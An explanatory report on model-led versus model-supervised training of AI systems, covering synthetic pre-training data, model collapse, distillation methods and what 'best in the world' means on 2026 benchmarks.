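# Whether a model trained mainly by another model can become the best in the world, and the evidence on model-led training

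## What it means for one model to train another

Some AI researchers forecast that companies will hand more and more of the training of their leading models to other models. They think a model trained mostly this way could become the best in the world.

Leading companies already use their own AI systems in research and development, so each generation contributes to the next, according to *When AI Builds AI* (2026), which grew out of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects the trend to go much further. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes his argument that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could come from the version before it "without human involvement". Researchers call the full form of this process recursive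 self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which in turn build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says "We are not there yet".

### The stages of training and the five jobs

A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. Training changes the weights so that the model's output improves by some measure.

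Training a model involves five jobs: writing the data, supplying the targets (the outputs the model should move towards), grading what the model produces, operating the run, and deciding what to try. For most of the field's history, people did these jobs or wrote the programs that did them. A model can now do at least part of each job, but the jobs that matter most differ between stages of training.

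Pre-training comes first and is usually the largest stage. The model reads trillions of tokens and learns to predict each one from those before it. If it gives the actual next token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, which is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training lowers the average loss. The target is the token that came next in the text, so whoever wrote the text also supplied the targets, and nobody needs to grade the predictions. Most of that text has come from people. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* lists public internet data and data from third parties among the training material of two of its 2026 models. Text that a model writes or rewrites is called synthetic data.

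Operating a run of this size takes skill. Engineers spread the computation over many machines and watch for signs of failure. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that these engineers rely on rules of thumb and on interventions made on the fly. In March 2026 there was little data on how well AI systems could help with this work. The decisions are also expensive, because someone has to choose the model's size, the mixture of text and the length of the run before most of the money is spent, and a mistake may not show for weeks.

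Pre-training produces a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Many developers then add mid-training, a shorter stage with the same next-token objective but more carefully selected data, including a larger share of material such as mathematics and code. OLMo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, went through pre-training, mid-training and then a stage for long documents, according to a chart in *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, from Nathan Lambert's newsletter and podcast Interconnects. Lambert worked on OLMo 3 with Timbers. Most of the work in mid-training is choosing and cleaning the data, and a model can help by filtering documents or rewriting them as exercises with solutions.

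Everything after this is post-training, which turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. The first step is normally supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts with example answers and the model learns to reproduce the answers. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT learned from example answers that people had written. Lambert writes on Interconnects that developers now use few human-written answers, at least in public recipes, and he guesses that synthetic data also has a much bigger role than human preferences.

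In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts and training adjusts it towards those that score well, which makes grading the central job. For InstructGPT, people compared pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learned to predict their preferences and then graded answers at scale. The training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, shifted the emphasis to large-scale reinforcement learning with external checks, which are tests that do not depend on a model's opinion, such as running code against its specification.

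Much professional work has no such simple test, so an industry now makes substitutes. *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, a forum post by invertedpassion (2026), describes how a data company might hire a specialist in cross-border buyouts to design a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets, a task and criteria for success. The laboratories buy thousands of these environments. Agents (models that act through tools over many steps) are starting to take over parts of the design work, including interviewing the specialist.

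Evaluation doesn't change a model's weights, but it guides the rest of training. Someone writes the test questions, someone grades the answers, and the results help determine which version to keep and what to change. Meta made this loop explicit in Llama 3, running six rounds of post-training and using the best models from one round to seed the next.

### Model-supervised and model-led training

Training is model-supervised when its data, targets or grades come from a model, whoever makes the decisions. It is model-led when a model makes most of the decisions about data, method and experiments.

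A training run can be model-supervised without being model-led. Suppose engineers want a small model that answers questions about tax. They prompt a large model to write 100,000 questions with answers, fine-tune the small model on them, and have the large model grade the results. The small model does badly on inheritance tax, so the engineers request 20,000 more examples on that subject and train it again. A model produced all the training answers and grades, but the engineers picked the task, chose the large model, noticed the weakness and decided how to fix it.

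Conversely, a model can lead a training run while supplying almost none of the training signal. For example, an agent with a computing budget could choose human-written textbooks as data and unit tests as the grader, and run dozens of experiments to find the best data mixture.

Model supervision is routine, but model leadership at the frontier (among models at or near the highest general capability of their time) is partial at most, judging by the *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026. Agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and in some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

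### Four measures of "mainly"

Saying that a model was "mainly" trained by another requires a unit of measurement, and there are at least four candidates. The table shows each one applied to an invented training run.

| Measure | What one counts | The invented run | Share from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | Text in pre-training, mid-training and fine-tuning | 6 trillion of 20 trillion tokens | 30% |
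| Training signal | Targets and grades, weighted by the computing spent on them | 48 points of 100 | 48% |
| Labour | Days of work | 30,000 of 40,000 days | 75% |
| Decisions | Major choices about data, method and experiments | 20 of 200 choices | 10% |

The signal figure weights each source by its share of the invented developer's computing. The developer uses 60% of its computing for text, and models wrote 30% of that text, which gives 18 points. The other 40% goes to reinforcement learning, where a model grades three quarters of the attempts, for another 30 points. Models therefore supply 48 points, people 42 and external checks 10, so no source has a majority. Counting each target and grade equally would instead reduce reinforcement learning's share to almost nothing. Twenty trillion tokens of text supply twenty trillion targets, whereas reinforcement learning might yield a few hundred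 million grades, often one for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

The model therefore did most of the training when measured by labour, but very little when measured by decisions. Such a gap is realistic because labour is already shifting to models faster than decision-making is. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that the company's research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. Taken at face value, this means agents accounted for about three quarters of all workdays, though nobody has shown that an agent and a researcher get the same amount done in a day. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that in a typical session people made most of the planning decisions (what to do), while Claude made most of the execution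 decisions (how to do it).

That last result also shows a weakness in the fourth measure. If every choice of a function name counts as a decision, models already make most decisions. The measure is informative only for choices with large consequences, so Chan and colleagues propose that companies track AI involvement in "high-stakes" decisions, such as those about research priorities, training runs and deployment. Companies can get headcount and the ratio of computing to total spending largely from their records. To measure the share of decisions made by models, which defines model-led training, they would have to agree on which decisions qualify and then survey staff, so the result would depend on people's own reports.

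### Who the trainer is

The trainer may be the student's predecessor, which is the case Clark has in mind. An older model writes data, grades attempts or runs experiments for a newer model that the developer intends to be better. This case bears directly on whether a student can surpass its trainer, because a successor that didn't would have little purpose.

When the trainer is a larger sibling, developers often want a cheaper model that keeps as much of the larger one's ability as possible. They get it by distillation, which trains a student to match a teacher's outputs or its probabilities for each token. The student can fully meet that goal and still be the weaker model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out Luna's post-training. Luna scores 156 on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, and Sol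 scores 161. Such a case is evidence about how much of the work a model can do, but it doesn't support the idea that the student will surpass its teacher.

Since early 2026 several developers have trained sets of specialist models to teach one general model. For MiMo Flash v2, the Chinese company Xiaomi trained about six teachers, each in its own domain, and then trained a general student on the teachers' judgments of the student's output. DeepSeek V4 used more than ten teachers, according to Interconnects. Such a student may beat every teacher on overall breadth without beating the mathematics teacher at mathematics, so whether it has surpassed its teachers depends on the test.

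The last kind of trainer is a rival's model. Timbers suspects that Chinese laboratories distil the leading closed models as well as their own specialist models. Distilling a leading model can close the gap quickly. But to surpass it, the student model needs something the rival did not supply, such as better data, more computing power or further reinforcement learning, and the rival's model is then no longer its only trainer.

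### What "best in the world" could mean

The easiest way to read "best in the world" is as first place on a broad index, such as the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Its fifth version combines nine evaluations and gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. To make it harder for developers to train on the test, 60% of the index uses private questions or held-out answers. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in early November 2026 with a score of 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). It kept the lead when OpenAI released two new models on November 17. The stronger of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62, up from its predecessor's 57, and came second, as the title of Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) suggests. No later change of leader is known as of early December.

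The lead does not last long, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was the leader on October 27, with 58, and stayed there for about two weeks. A forecast that a model-led system will become the best should therefore specify for how long, or a brief lead between two releases could satisfy it.

A claim that a model is the best in the world should also name the index it relies on. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads Fable 5.2 by 19.3% to 16.4% on GDPx, a set of 206 difficult tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. They add that safety filters, which block some requests in biology and cybersecurity, lower both models' scores. Small leads may also be noise. In Epoch AI's figures from the summer of 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked first with 162.5 (90% confidence interval 159.3 to 165.8), but the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro,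 Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all fell within that interval.

A stricter reading of "best" requires first place on most individual tasks. Fable 5.2, the present leader, has a weaker claim by this standard. In Artificial Analysis's results, it is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on hard physics problems, factual accuracy and a general test of reasoning and knowledge, but behind on scientific research tasks, building interactive 3D scenes and a trial benchmark for robotics.

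The strictest reading of "best in the world" includes models that no outsider can use. Laboratories use their strongest systems internally before release. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in a post quoted by Liberty that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was not generally available, and that some plans moved forward by six months. An unreleased system like this may well be the one that trains a new model. The student could then top every public index on the day of its release and still be weaker than its trainer, and nobody outside the company would be able to tell.

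## Training text written by models

A model's contribution to training is easiest to measure when it writes the data, because the text can be counted in tokens. Models now write trillions of tokens for pre-training and mid-training. One reason is that training runs have begun to need more good human text than is available, and repeating the same pages helps less each time. The web also has too little of some kinds of text that developers want. In *BeyondWeb* (2025), DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, had GPT-4o label 10,000 web documents and found that under 2.7% were conversational, although chat is a main use of the finished models.

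### From web page to training text

A model can shape training data by scoring pages written by people, so that developers keep only the best. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a filter that rates web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, based on the judgments of Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of pages that scored 4 or 5, and an identical model on pages that scored 0 or 1. The first model averaged 11.82 across twelve benchmarks, and the second averaged 8.83.

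The other methods produce new text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing document as, for example, an encyclopedia entry or a list of questions and answers. In textbook-style generation, the model is given a topic or a few keywords and fills in the content from what it learned in training. Cosmopedia, an open dataset of this second kind, contains over 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the model Mixtral-8x7B.

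Models also write problems with solutions. One of Niklaus and colleagues' prompts turns any web page into a mathematical word problem with a worked answer, but they found that tidily formatted answers could still contain wrong arithmetic. *It's All Training* (2026), by the company Pleias and academic partners, describes a more reliable method for the arithmetic part of a dataset called SYNTH. A program takes about 3,000 problem templates, changes the numbers and recomputes each solution symbolically, so the final answer doesn't depend on a model.

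The Chinese company Moonshot AI sets out a full rephrasing pipeline in its technical report *Kimi K2* (2025). For text rich in facts, it works like this:

1. Staff write a range of prompts. Each asks a model to restate a text faithfully, in a different style or from a different perspective.
2. A program cuts a long passage into chunks, because models tend to shorten long texts when they rewrite them in one go. In the report's diagram the chunks are 256 tokens long and the whole passage 4,096.
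3. The model rewrites the first chunk. It then rewrites the second with the earlier text in view, and so on to the end, which keeps the passage coherent.
4. The program joins the rewritten chunks.
5. An automatic check compares the meaning of the new passage with that of the original, as a first quality control before training.

Moonshot tested the method on an early version of Kimi K2, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Training on the raw Wikipedia text ten times gave 23.76% accuracy. Training on one rephrased version ten times gave 27.39%, and training on ten different rephrasings once each gave 28.94%. The model saw every fact about ten times in each case, so the gains came from the rewording. The first rephrasing accounted for about 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, and variety added the rest. In the actual training run, Moonshot rephrased each collection at most twice, and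 it lists factual accuracy and hallucination among the unsolved problems of using the method at larger scale.

### What controlled comparisons found

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They trained otherwise identical models on human text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two, then measured the loss on text the models hadn't seen. The human text was unfiltered web pages. In the main experiments, one 7-billion-parameter model produced all the synthetic text by rephrasing web pages in two styles and writing textbook chapters.

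Models learned no faster from rephrased text alone than from web pages. But with a large data budget, a mixture of one third rephrased text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web pages alone. Textbook chapters did worse than rephrased text. A model trained only on them had a notably higher loss than one trained on web pages, and a mixture with two thirds textbook text was also worse than web pages. A mixture with one third textbook text did better than web pages after about 20 billion tokens. The fitted curves also suggest that a high share of synthetic text hurts larger models more. This would matter for frontier models, although they are far larger than the 3 billion parameters tested here.

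DatologyAI reports a speed-up of similar size. Its 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 60% web text and 40% synthetic text, needed 23.2 billion tokens to match a model trained on 180 billion tokens of web text alone. The comparison favors rephrasing because the company rewrote pages from a selected, high-quality collection, while the other model was trained on web text with minimal curation. Better source pages may therefore explain part of the gain.

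Smaller tests in *BeyondWeb* are more informative. In each, DatologyAI trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens, keeping half as human-written web text and varying the other half.

| The other 10 billion tokens | Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| More human-written web text | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of web documents | 46.2% |
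| A model's summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
| Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Rephrasings of the same web text | 49.2% |
| DatologyAI's full method | 50.4% |

Gaps of less than a point could be noise. The larger gap is striking because rephrasings of text already in the model's training data helped it more than the same amount of new human text did. But the model that wrote the rephrasings was itself trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, so they may contain information from that training. DatologyAI makes the same qualification about the continuations.

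Niklaus and colleagues tested which kinds of rewriting produce better training text. Each of their runs mixed equal parts of rephrased text and high-scoring web pages. The baseline was DCLM, the best human-written collection they tried, which scored 13.77. Most prompts from earlier work did no better than DCLM, but rewriting pages as mathematical problems scored 15.31, and rewriting them as tables with a question scored 14.83. Rewriting also made low-scoring pages useful. A model trained on half high-scoring pages and half rewritten low-scoring pages scored 12.99, against 11.82 for high-scoring pages alone.

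The two academic-style studies disagree about the best share of model-written text. Kang and colleagues put it at about 30% for rephrased text, whereas Niklaus and colleagues got their highest scores with 60% to 80%. Much of the gap probably comes from their different measures. Kang and colleagues measured loss on ordinary text, which depends on how well a model predicts human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used benchmarks, which test how well it answers questions, and many of their successful prompts produce text in that form. They warn against mistaking data that resembles the test for data that is better in general. Their table format raised one reading-comprehension score by 18.72 points but lowered HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, from 9.25 to 7.66. The human-written text also differed, since Kang and colleagues left their web pages unfiltered. A developer planning a frontier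 run couldn't safely rely on either figure.

The three studies largely agree that the writing model does not need to be large. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter writer beat a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion writer was no better and, for one style, was worse. DatologyAI saw little improvement beyond 3 billion parameters. Niklaus and colleagues found that about 1 billion was enough for most prompts, even when the student had 6.2 billion. That student scored 16.85 with text from the 1-billion writer and 16.69 with text from a 27-billion one. So a student can benefit from text written by a much smaller model, as long as the smaller model has a human document to work from.

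A model that follows rewriting instructions more closely can also produce worse training text. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematical rewrites by each of two models of the same size. Qwen 3 always supplied a problem and a solution, but 115 of its rewrites began with identical text. SmolLM2 gave complete solutions only 68% of the time, but none of its openings appeared more than three times. Across the four new formats, student models trained on SmolLM2's text scored 16.55 on average, against 14.49 for those trained on Qwen 3's. Repetitive phrasing seems to have lowered scores more than missing solutions did.

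SYNTH is the extreme case, because models trained on it see no ordinary web text. A 600-million-parameter model trained on it beat identical models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after Pleias gave those two models some extra training in answering questions. It did less well on tests of broad web knowledge. SYNTH also scored only 10.03 in Niklaus and colleagues' comparison, behind DCLM and plain high-scoring web pages. This may be partly because their benchmarks are all in English, while about a fifth of SYNTH isn't. The results for purely synthetic training depend on the test, and the case for mixing in human text is stronger.

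### Model collapse

All these experiments cover one generation, in which an existing model writes text and a new model is trained on it. If each new model then writes the training text for the next, errors could build up.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of language models and of simpler statistical models. Each model learned from a fixed number of samples generated by its predecessor. Rare events in the original data disappeared, and the models' output became less varied. Researchers call this degradation model collapse.

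Rare information is lost first because a sample can easily miss it. Suppose a fact appears once in every 10,000 documents, and each generation of models learns from 10,000 documents sampled from the previous generation. The chance that the first sample misses the fact is about 37%. If each model exactly reproduces the frequencies in its sample, a fact that one sample misses never returns, and the chance that it has gone by the fifth sample is about 73%. Real language models generalise from their data rather than copying frequencies exactly, but they lose rare information too.

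Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that earlier experiments replaced old data with new data, whereas developers normally keep their old data and add to it. The researchers trained sequences of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on a collection of children's stories. At each step, the latest model wrote a new collection of the same size. The loss on held-out stories rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

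The researchers also tried replacing the old stories with an ever larger, purely synthetic collection. The models still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data didn't fully explain the difference. Keeping the old data didn't fully protect image models trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses faded from their output. In the language experiment, even the "real" data came from models, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories.

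Linear regression makes the contrast exact. Suppose that an output *y* is a weighted sum of *d* inputs plus random noise with variance σ². A statistician collects *T* examples and estimates the weights by least squares. Because of the noise, the estimate misses the true weights, and its expected squared error on new cases (leaving out the noise in those cases themselves) is

*c* = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

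The fitted model now labels the same inputs, with fresh noise of the same size, and a second model learns from those labels.

If the new labels replace the old ones, the second model inherits the first model's error and adds an independent error. Each generation adds *c* to the expected error, so after *n* generations it is *nc*.

If the data accumulate, model *n* learns from *n* equal batches, of which the first is real. Its estimate is the average of the estimates from the separate batches. The first *n* − 1 batches average out to the weights of model *n* − 1. The newest batch gives those same weights plus a fresh error, but it makes up only 1/*n* of the data, so only 1/*n* of the fresh error gets through. Squaring turns that into *c*/*n*². The total is

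*c* (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²),

which never exceeds *c* × π²/6, or about 1.64*c*.

With 10 inputs, 111 examples and a noise variance of 1, *c* is 0.1, and the errors are shown below. The middle column is for a synthetic dataset that keeps growing and contains no real data. Each generation adds *c*/*n* to the error, so the error grows logarithmically.

| Generation | New data replace old | Replaced by a growing synthetic set | Data accumulate |
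|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 |

By generation 100 only 1% of the accumulated data is real, but that is still enough to limit the error. Even so, each generation is slightly worse than the one before, so the first model is the best. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work that also found that accumulating too much synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data. Keeping the human text therefore addresses the fear of collapse but gives no reason to expect a successor to be better. Improvement requires a step that distinguishes good output from bad, which the regression loop lacks.

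Later theory is less reassuring than the accumulation result alone. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data and lists two remedies: keeping the old data or regularly adding real data. Adding real data may not be enough, however. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) studies a type of model used mainly for images and finds that, even with a fixed share of fresh real data in each round, one source of error in the sampling process is enough to make the models drift away from the real data. According to the survey in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), stability depends on how good the first model is, how much real data remains and how the size of the training set changes.

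*Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that, even within a single generation, a synthetic share as small as 0.1% can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Kang and colleagues did not see this effect in practice with rephrased text. They point out that the theory uses simplified models such as regression, and that the language experiments supporting it were simple. Their textbook-style data, however, did behave roughly as the collapse papers predict. A plausible reason for the difference is that a rephrased page still carries the content of a particular human document, including its rare facts, while a textbook chapter written from keywords contains only what the model tends to write.

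Developers also filter the output and keep the original pages, and neither was done in the experiments where models collapsed. The remaining risk is that rare knowledge and unusual phrasing could slowly become less common over several generations of large models, without much effect on average benchmark scores. The language-model experiments that run for several generations use models with at most 125 million parameters.

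### New information or rearranged text

Most synthetic pre-training text rearranges what people wrote. Summaries by an 8-billion-parameter model were nearly as good for training as Cosmopedia's textbooks, and very small models were good enough for rephrasing. If the text's value came mainly from the model's own knowledge, larger models should have produced clearly better text.

Mathematically, a program that takes in human text and random numbers cannot output more information about the world than the text contained. But what a student model learns depends on what it can extract from the text with limited computing, and it may learn little from a fact that appears once in an awkward sentence. Restating the fact five ways may let the student learn it for the first time, even though this adds no information about the world.

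When a model rewrites a page, it also draws on the human text it was trained on, so the new page may have many unseen sources besides the original. Computation can also produce statements that nobody had written down. When Pleias's program changes the numbers in a problem and works out the solution, it creates a new example that follows logically from the template. Mathematics and code offer plenty of room for this because a program can check the results, whereas a model writing about medieval trade has no equivalent way to go beyond its sources.

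The amount of human text behind a synthetic corpus varies widely. SYNTH has almost 80 billion tokens, and its main source is about 80 million tokens from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, a thousandfold expansion. That ratio leaves out the text used to train the models that wrote SYNTH. Pleias built one of those models on Google's Gemma 3 and trained them on examples from a frontier model. Both Gemma 3 and the frontier model had learned from very large collections of text. Moonshot rephrases each collection at most twice, so its synthetic text has much more human source text relative to its size.

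### Synthetic shares and who sets them

Few developers publish the synthetic share of their pre-training data, and the figures they do give are hard to compare. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving this share for a large model. DatologyAI, which curated all the pre-training data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens: about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The full mixture held 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on 17 trillion of them. If the mixture included everything DatologyAI generated, a little over 40% of it was synthetic.

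NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) combines filtered human pages and synthetic ones in a single category, which made up about 49% of the data in the first three quarters of pre-training and 38% in the last quarter. Because that category included human text and other categories also contained synthetic text, the total synthetic share could be well above or below those figures.

Such data spreads from one developer to another. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of which came from the Nemotron datasets, so NVIDIA's filters and text-generating models shaped most of another developer's training data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Korean company SKT generated new synthetic text with its own models and other developers' open models. The share of human-written text is also uncertain, because Motif's developers collected web pages until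 March 2026, and some of those pages presumably contained unlabelled chatbot text.

Where the reports describe how the training mixture was chosen, people chose it. Pleias's researchers added 8,698 articles on law, medicine and chemistry after intermediate tests exposed gaps. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's staff gave similar weight to sources of similar estimated quality and moved to better sources late in the run. As far as these reports show, this training is model-supervised rather than model-led, because people chose the filters and set the thresholds, even if a filter then accepted or rejected billions of pages.

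*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) shows how people and models divided the work on a smaller job, extra training in Indian languages. A model translated English documents, and automatic checks filtered the translations. NVIDIA's staff tried several mixtures and gave 10% of a 100-billion-token budget to Indian-language text, both synthetic and natural. Larger shares had produced further gains, but each increase added less. People also read a sample of the translations to improve the prompts and the checks, but most of the documents went into training without a person reading them.

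## Teaching a model from another model's outputs

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's own outputs, whereas a model that rewrites web pages mostly passes on what people wrote. In 2026, several developers used distillation to build their largest models as well as their cheaper ones.

### Three forms of distillation

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. This needs only text, so it works with any model the developer can query. For its 2025 article *On-Policy Distillation*, the American AI company Thinking Machines trained the base version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, on another model's answers to 400,000 prompts. The student reached 60% on AIME 2024, a set of American mathematics competition problems. Progress slowed as the data grew, and the company estimated that reaching 70% would take about 2 million prompts.

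An answer records only the token that the teacher picked at each step. Training the student to match the teacher's probabilities gives it more information, because they also show how likely the alternatives were. This requires access to those probabilities, which a company usually has only for its own models and for openly released ones.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which can run in either direction. Let *p*(*v*) be the teacher's probability for token *v* and *q*(*v*) the student's, given the same preceding text. Summing over all tokens,

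forward KL = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

reverse KL = Σ *q*(*v*) ln [*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*)].

Both are zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5 each. Then

forward KL = 0.9 ln (0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln (0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

reverse KL = 0.5 ln (0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln (0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51.

Forward KL weights each token by the teacher's probability, so it is large when the student gives almost no probability to tokens the teacher often produces. Reverse KL uses the student's probability instead, so it is large when the student often produces tokens the teacher rarely would. The reverse value is higher here because the student gives a probability of 0.5 to a token that the teacher gives 0.1.

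The choice matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Suppose a teacher assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, so two continuations are good and one is bad.

| Student | Its probabilities | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to one good token | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Spreads its probability evenly | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

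Forward KL is lower for the student that spreads its probability evenly, although that student would write the bad token a third of the time. Training with reverse KL instead favors the student that puts most of its probability on one good continuation, which seldom makes a mistake but has almost lost the other good continuation.

Both methods normally train the student on text that the teacher generated. In use, however, the student continues its own text, and an early mistake can lead it into situations that never came up in the teacher's answers. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the attempts (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a model's way of choosing what to do). The teacher then computes how likely it would have been to generate each token in an attempt.

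In the common version, the score for a token is ln *p* − ln *q*. In the two-token example, the student scores +0.59 when it writes the teacher's preferred token and −1.61 when it writes the other. It writes each token half the time, so its average score is −0.51, the negative of the reverse KL. Training towards higher scores therefore reduces the reverse KL.

These scores measure agreement with the teacher, not whether an answer is right. In an example from Thinking Machines, a small student model treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and did not account for them melting. The teacher penalised the tokens that began the wrong lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it.

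It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from training on text the student writes. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) separately varied who wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate (the size of each training step). Student-written text could help on harder tasks, but the other two factors explained substantially more of the differences. The students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote at most 2,000 tokens, so the result may not hold for agents that work for hours. In practice, the choice of writer also doesn't determine the KL direction. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a report on a model for engineering work, describes training on student-written text with forward KL.

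### Cheaper than reinforcement learning, but dependent on it

Reinforcement learning often gives one grade for an entire attempt, while a teacher model scores every token. The Qwen3 Technical Report, whose figures Thinking Machines reproduces, compares the two methods on a model that had already learned from a teacher's answers.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | GPU hours |
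|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation scored higher with a tenth of the computing, but it relied on a teacher that someone had already paid to train. In Thinking Machines' own attempt, the student's score on the same test rose from 60% to 70% in about 150 steps. The company estimated that this used between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computing that further fine-tuning on a teacher's answers would have needed.

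In another of its experiments, the teacher was no larger than the student. The researchers trained a base model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then used the trained model to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy caught up with its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, compared with 70 for reinforcement learning, and the researchers estimated that it needed 50 to 100 times less computing overall. Even when the copy practised on only one problem, attempting it 5,120 times, it came close to the teacher's performance.

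In Thinking Machines' interpretation, reinforcement learning uses most of its computing to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies only the final strategy. If so, a developer can save that computing when copying a skill from an existing model, but must still run the search for a skill that no existing model has.

### Merging specialists into one model

That difference in cost is part of the appeal of multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the method behind the sets of specialist teachers at Xiaomi, DeepSeek and NVIDIA. Another part is that skills compete. When a developer trains one model on mathematics, code and agent tasks together, gains in one area eventually come at the expense of another. Specialists avoid this conflict, and separate teams can build them in parallel, as Interconnects points out. The method works as follows:

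1. Engineers fine-tune a base model on example answers, which gives a common starting model.
2. They make several copies and train each in one domain, mostly by reinforcement learning. Where possible, external checks such as unit tests grade the attempts. These copies become the teachers.
3. The student, which is usually the starting model or a somewhat improved version of it, attempts tasks from every domain.
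4. A program sends each attempt to the teacher for that domain, which scores every token.
5. Training adjusts the student towards the tokens that scored well, and the student makes new attempts.
6. Some developers then turn the improved student into a new set of teachers and repeat the process.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) names six domains: search, coding, general tool use, mathematics, general reasoning and safety. The final student scored higher than the best teacher on eight of twelve benchmarks. But on five of the twelve, the best teacher was the student itself before this stage. On the other seven, the best teacher was a separately trained model, and the student beat it on five, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. The student lost by 0.8 points on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, and by 6.3 on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches.

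Small wins like these could be noise. They also don't come from the teachers' scores alone, because by default Xiaomi adds a reward for the outcome of the whole attempt. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the same addition in a later model, MiMo-V2.5, as a way to keep the student from being limited by any single teacher's ability.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the method on a larger scale, with a student of up to 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek had finished its previous model with reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but for V4 it replaced that stage entirely with on-policy distillation. The specialists differ in subject and in how long they reason, because the final model offers three levels of effort.

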